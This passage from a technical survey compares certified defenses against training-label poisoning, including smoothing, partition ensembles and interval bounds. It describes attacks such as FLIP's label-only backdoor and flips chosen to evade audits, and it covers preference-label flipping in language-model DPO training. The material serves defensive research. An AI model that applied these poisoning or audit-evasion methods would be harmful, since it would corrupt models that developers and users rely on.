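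Their headline result is that fewer partitions can certify more. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and a penalty of λ = 100, an ensemble of 10 models has a median of 219 flips, against 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the medians are 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they need converting before one can compare them with the older ones:

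| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Flips survived by half of all test images | Flips survived by half of the correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ridge regression | 175 | about 245 |
| SS-DPA, 1,000 models | 392 | between 392 and 500 |
| EnsembleCert, 10 kernel regressions | – | 219 |
| EnsembleCert, 1,000 kernel regressions | – | 173 |

Neither of the 2026 medians beats SS-DPA's 2020 result. The gain from using fewer partitions was found in one strongly regularized type of model, and it reverses when the penalty is weak. At λ = 0.01, the median on CIFAR-10 grows almost in proportion to the number of models. The trend changes somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. The same λ also regularizes a model trained on 50 images much more strongly than one trained on 5,000, so a fairer test would let each ensemble use its own best penalty. For support vector machines with a very small C, the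 number of partitions made little difference on CIFAR-10.

### A formula to check before using one comparison

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert with smoothed linear classifiers as the individual models, again on CIFAR-10. They report much higher certified accuracy than with SS-DPA's black-box count, and a single smoothed model again beat the ensemble. But their appendix gives the radius formula for two classes, although the noise it describes draws labels from all ten.

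With ten classes, that formula makes the radius 51% too large at q = 0.012 and 122% too large at q = 0.1. If the code follows the printed formula, this experiment overstates EnsembleCert's advantage over SS-DPA, because SS-DPA's count doesn't use the formula. The comparison between the single model and its ensemble is less affected, since both use the formula.

The inflated radii may still be valid. With fixed weights, the correct formula gives less than half of the real radius, so the predictions can withstand the number of flips claimed by a radius that is 51% too large, but they might not if it is 122% too large. Anyone relying on these curves should check the per-flip term in the published code or replace the smoothing certificate with the exact count.

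### Networks of ordinary width

Certificates remain weak for the networks people train in practice. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2025), by Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues, bounds the values each parameter could take after every training step under any allowed attack. It certifies a prediction if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score. This method resembles the interval method for decision trees and has the same weakness. The ranges widen with each step, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues they can become useless within a few iterations, especially with many classes.

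Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested these bounds on a linear layer over SimCLR features, trained for only two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert certified more at every setting they tried, but the models weren't identical, so the proof method isn't the only source of the difference. EnsembleCert can still use the interval bounds to find how many flips each model provably withstands, by allowing one more flip at a time until the proof fails. On CIFAR-10 with few partitions, this certified substantially more than SS-DPA did for the same models.

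*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, by Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, instead describes training the model on labels that a simulated attacker has altered. This may well make a classifier harder to attack, but it gives no certificate, and a stronger attacker than the simulated one may still succeed. An operator can use it to improve a model and then certify that model by other means, provided that the proof covers the altered training procedure.

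### Matching the method to the learner and the labels

| Method | Learners it covers | Main cost | How close the radius is to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing by sampling | Any | 100,000 trainings for about 20 flips | Usually far below |
| Smoothing with the Chernoff bound | Ridge regression on fixed features | A few passes over the labels per prediction | At most half, with the published formula |
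| SS-DPA | Any deterministic learner that works with few labels | One short training per partition | Exact only if one flip can turn a model |
| EnsembleCert | Ensembles of models that have their own certificates | 5 seconds to 2 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, for 50 to 500 models | Close, if the models' certificates are |
| Sorting | Any score that is linear in the labels | One sort per rival class | Exact |
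| LabelCert | Support vector machines, very wide networks | A search that is practical for a few hundred labels | Exact |
| Interval bounds | Small networks | Repeating the training with ranges for every budget | Far below after a few steps |

If a linear model on label-free features is accurate enough, sorting is the obvious choice because it takes less computation than the Chernoff bound and certifies the full radius. If the task needs a nonlinear model, SS-DPA is the most practical option, as long as there are enough labels to partition.

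Graph data often fails that condition. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Cora-ML, a standard graph data set with seven classes, in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. With 281 partitions, each model would get four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 partitions, the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single network.

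Their remedy is to generate more labels within each partition. The program spreads the few real labels along the graph's connections to neighboring nodes, trains a model on the result, and adds that model's most confident predictions as further labels. Each partition starts only from its own real labels, so a flip still affects a single model and the vote-counting proof holds. The generated labels can be wrong, and such errors reduce accuracy but don't invalidate the certificate. Gosch and colleagues report consistently larger guarantees than with plain partitioning. They suggest the idea may also help outside graphs, for instance where a lender has many loan applications but knows the outcomes of only a few loans.

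## Deciding which attacks a label-flip guarantee covers

The proofs behind smoothing, sorting and SS-DPA all compare two training sets with the same inputs and different labels. They don't depend on who changed the labels or why, so a certificate also covers annotators' mistakes, as long as mistakes and attacks together stay within the radius. The proofs no longer apply if an attacker changes anything other than labels.

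In ridge regression with a fixed λ, label flips do not change the weights α, but changing the training inputs alters the feature table X and can change the weight of every training example. In the earlier case of 1,000 training examples with identical inputs, 800 of them labeled 1, an attacker needs about 300 flips to lower the score from 0.8 to one half. But if their single feature equals 1 and there is no penalty, adding one example with label 0 and a feature value of 25 lowers the score to 800/(1,000 + 25²) = 0.49.

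| What the attacker does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flips labels, or swaps an example for a copy with another label | Yes | The inputs stay the same |
| Adds or removes examples | No | X gains or loses rows |
| Alters training inputs but keeps their labels | No | Rows of X change |
| Plants a backdoor by flipping labels only | Yes, separately for each input | An input with the trigger is one more test example |
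| Plants a backdoor with marked training examples | No | X changes |
| Disguises the message to be classified | No | Each certificate belongs to one test input |

An attacker may also adapt to what the model has learned so far. If he flips ten labels a week for twelve weeks and the operator retrains on all the data, a certificate for 120 flips covers everything he did. But if the filter's verdicts decide which messages users see and report, early flips also affect which messages enter the training set later, and the certificate no longer applies. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study attackers who watch a model learn and choose each poisoned example accordingly. For linear classifiers that update after every example, they bound the long-run average loss such an attacker can cause, but not the effect on any particular prediction.

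### Altered images with correct labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their method as the first certified defense against clean-label attacks. They argue that altering an image until it no longer matches its label is "theoretically equivalent" to changing the label instead. Both changes leave a mismatched pair in the training set, but that is not enough for the proof to cover both.

The certificate relies on a limit on the divergence between the distributions of noisy training sets before and after the attack. The defender's noise changes only labels, so if the attack alters an image, every noisy training set contains the original image before the attack and the altered one afterwards. No training set can arise in both cases, so the divergence is infinite and no vote share is high enough to certify the prediction.

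A small alteration can also do far more damage than a flip. Suppose the 1,000 examples now have two features with values (1, 0), the test example has (1, 1), and the ridge penalty λ is 0.001. The score is again 0.8, and an attacker again needs about 300 flips. But changing one example labeled 0 from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) lowers the score to −6.5, because the second feature is zero in every other training example and this one determines its coefficient almost alone. With λ = 1, the same change would lower the score only to 0.72. The label-flip certificate doesn't test for this weakness.

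In their conclusion, Rosenfeld and colleagues leave it to future work to add noise to the training inputs to cover other types of poisoning. This conclusion describes their method's coverage more accurately than the clean-label claim does.

Partition aggregation can cover altered images if each model learns only from its own partition, because its proof allows a corrupted model to cast any vote. SS-DPA lacks this protection because it learns shared features from all the training images and sorts the images to form the partitions, so one altered image could affect every model.

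### Backdoors planted by labels alone

An attacker can plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in any training image. Dey and Islam (2026) study one such attack, called FLIP, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. The attacker first trains models on an ordinary backdoored copy of the data, with the trigger in the images, and records how their parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that make the parameters of a model trained on the clean images change in the same way, and flips the labels where this search most strongly favors a wrong class.

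Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern that changed no pixel by more than 6 levels out of 255. After training on the flipped labels, a standard image network classified 99.7% of trucks with the pattern as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only three percentage points.

A label-flip certificate covers this attack because the training images stay the same. A truck with the pattern is an ordinary test example with its own weights and radius. If that radius is at least 1,500, the flips can't have changed the prediction. The operator can check the radius of each image as it arrives, but he can't promise in advance that no trigger will work.

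As with any such certificate, the certified class may be wrong, and here the pattern may have caused the error. With clean labels, the network classified 6.1% of dogs with the pattern as cats.

No CIFAR-10 certificate reported so far covers 1,500 flips. The smoothed classifier does better than chance only up to 427 flips, and SS-DPA with 1,000 models can't certify more than 500. FLIP might still fail against those classifiers, because it targets a network that learns its features from the flipped labels, whereas the certified classifiers use features learned without labels. Dey and Islam didn't attack a classifier of that kind, and they tested no budget other than 1,500.

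Their own defense is an audit that looks for suspicious labels, deletes those examples and retrains the network. One version checks whether an image's nearest neighbors have the same label. They measured how often this check rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. For dogs relabeled as cats, this happened 55% of the time with features from the poisoned network, barely better than guessing, and 97% of the time with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without these labels. Features from the same network trained on clean labels gave 99.5%, so the poisoned labels had degraded the features.

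Another version flags images that are closer to the average image of another class than to the average of their own class. With DINOv2 features, this audit deleted 2,981 images in the truck attack and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. In the other three attacks, which were between pairs of more similar classes, about 24% of images with the trigger were still classified as the attacker's class. SPECTRE, an earlier defense that searches the poisoned network's features, had to delete 10,000 images to cut the truck attack's success rate to 1%.

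Audits that find flipped labels well don't always produce safer models. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method, scored slightly higher than this audit on the same measure of detection. But when both deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 26% after this audit. An attacker who knows the audit can also evade it. When the attacker chose flips that the audit based on class averages would rate as harmless, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbor check found 58.5%. Restricting the flips this way also weakened the attack, which succeeded about 24% of the time after the audit and only four or five percentage points more often without one.

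An operator can't run an audit and then certify only the training on what remains. The audit uses the labels to decide which examples to delete, so a flipped label can change X. The certificate would have to cover the audit and the training together. SS-DPA allows this if the operator audits each partition separately, using only that partition's labels and shared features computed without labels, because a flip then still affects only one model.

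### Noise on features and random subsets

Wang and colleagues (2020) and Weber and colleagues, whose method is called RAB, extended randomized smoothing to backdoor attacks by adding noise to the training data.

With Gaussian noise on every training feature, the two-class limit for test images, σ × Φ⁻¹(p), applies to the combined length of all the attacker's changes. If he moves r examples by a distance d each, that length is √r × d. At the limit of 1.16 from the earlier example, he may move one image by 1.16 or 100 images by 0.116 each. The guarantee is therefore suited to attacks that add a faint trigger to a few images, but not to attacks that replace whole images.

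Random subsampling allows any change to an example. In 2021, Jia and colleagues derived certificates for bagging with k random draws per model from n examples. If the attacker changes r examples and the draws are with replacement, a model avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. The winning class can lose votes only from the remaining models, so its majority is safe if

p − (1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ) > ½.

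If each bagged model is trained on 50 draws from 60,000 examples, a unanimous vote is certified against 826 changes of any kind. Estimating p from trained models lowers that number only slightly, because the vote share doesn't have to be extremely close to 1. If 1,000 sampled models all agree, the operator can certify 809 changes with 99.9% confidence. With label noise of q = 0.3, the KL bound certified only 12 flips even when 100,000 models were unanimous. But each bagged model is trained on only 50 examples, so it may be less accurate.

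BagFlip (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines the two ideas by drawing a random subset and then adding noise to it. Suppose the defender flips each drawn label with probability q. If the noise processes with and without the attack are matched as closely as possible, a draw from a flipped example has the same noisy label in both with probability 2q. This reduces the probability that the attack affects a given draw from r/n to (1 − 2q) × r/n. At q = 0.3, the limit for a unanimous vote rises from 826 to 2,065 flips, although the noise also makes a unanimous vote less likely. Bose and colleagues describe BagFlip as independent of the model and effective against poisoning both with and without a trigger. Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework covers such combinations more generally.

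Subsampling also covers backdoors that use marked training images, because its proof allows any change to the training examples. This guarantee applies to each input separately. If the defender wants an image to keep its class when someone adds the trigger to it, the defender has to add noise to the test image as well.

### When smoothing protects only the test image

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) attacks the older kind of smoothing, which protects a trained model against small changes to the test image but gives no guarantee about the training data. The attack does not break the certificates described here, though the paper's title may suggest that it does.

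Mehra and colleagues imperceptibly altered the training images of one class and kept their labels, and the average certified radius for that class fell by more than 30%. The remaining certificates were still correct for the poisoned model, but they covered smaller changes to the test image. The radius of a certificate against training-label flips is a number of flipped labels, so the two radii can't be compared.

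Poison designed for ordinary training had little effect on models trained with noise, so attacking those models required a new method. On CIFAR-10, the original poison reduced accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4% with ordinary training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% with Gaussian noise. These results come from one attack and don't guarantee robustness against others.

### Preference labels for language models

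Developers also train language models on labels that mark which of two responses a person preferred. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns directly from such pairs, and an attacker can flip a label by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Even random flips do damage. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on clean labels, and 34.5% with 30% flipped. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse as the share of random flips rose. Its own method held up best but has no robustness certificate.

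In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify models trained on preferences, using partitions instead of smoothing. They split the preference data into 20 parts, train a model on each, and have the models vote on every token (a word or part of a word). A wrong token would change the text that all the models use to predict later tokens, so the certificate for a passage is only as large as the smallest certificate for any of its tokens.

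The table shows how often the first token of a response provably stays the same. In the run-off version, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Changed pairs | OLMo-1B, plain vote | OLMo-1B, run-off | Gemma2-2B, plain vote | Gemma2-2B, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 45.2% | 90.6% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 9.6% | 42.4% |

With 20 models, a plain vote can certify robustness to at most nine changes. Even against a single change, it guarantees on average only about the first six tokens of a response.

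These certificates cover any change to a pair, including a flip. Ghitu and Wicker define the budget as the number of pairs that appear in one data set but not the other, so a flip counts twice, once for the old pair and once for the new. But a flip corrupts only one of the voting models if the operator assigns pairs to partitions without looking at the preference. If the assignment depends on the preference, the flipped pair may move to another partition and corrupt two models. Because the models generate text with some randomness, the proof holds only if the operator fixes their random seeds.

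For many uses, proving that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output is enough. Ghitu and Wicker certify this for an ensemble that chooses software tools, trained on 50,000 examples split into 500 partitions. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The training examples show correct tool calls and contain no preferences. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time and took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

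Their collective certificates need more caution. These limit how many of 100 prompts one poisoned data set can affect, so they don't protect a chosen prompt. For OLMo-1B at nine changes, the collective method raises the share of first tokens that provably stay the same only from 45.5% to 46.3%, but it raises the share that provably avoid the harmful token from 54.8% to 99%. Under the printed formula, the attacker can change only models that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the accompanying proof, these are the models he can't use. If the code that produced the 99% follows the printed formula, that figure is too high.

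In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) bound how far any K flips can move a model. They study log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a pair changes its gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters, so the defender can calculate each pair's possible impact in advance and remove the K pairs that could have the most impact. Let Δ bound the error in the gradient, including the error from removing good data, and μ measure how strongly the remaining data hold the parameters in place. The parameters then end up at most Δ/μ from those of a model trained on clean data, and the KL divergence between the two models' responses is at most ½(Δ/μ)². The proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region.

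This limits the drift but doesn't prove that any response stays the same, and the limit can be very loose. Their main experiment has 160,000 pairs and 384 features. If every pair had an impact of 1 and the attacker flipped 1% of them, the closed-form Δ would be 0.03 and μ at most 0.00065, so the limit on the divergence would be at least 1,000. The divergences they measured with 30% of the labels flipped were below 0.2. In one attack on the highest-impact pairs, removing pairs reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, but this is weak evidence about other attacks.

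A simpler case allows an exact certificate. Suppose a developer fits a reward model, which scores responses, by ridge regression on the difference between the two responses' features in each pair. If the features are frozen, the order within each pair is fixed, and the label is +1 or −1 depending on which response won, the predicted preference between two new responses is linear in the labels. Sorting the labels' contributions to that prediction gives the exact number of preference flips it can withstand. This certificate doesn't cover a language model that the developer later trains with those rewards, because a flip that leaves one comparison unchanged can still shift many of the scores used in training.
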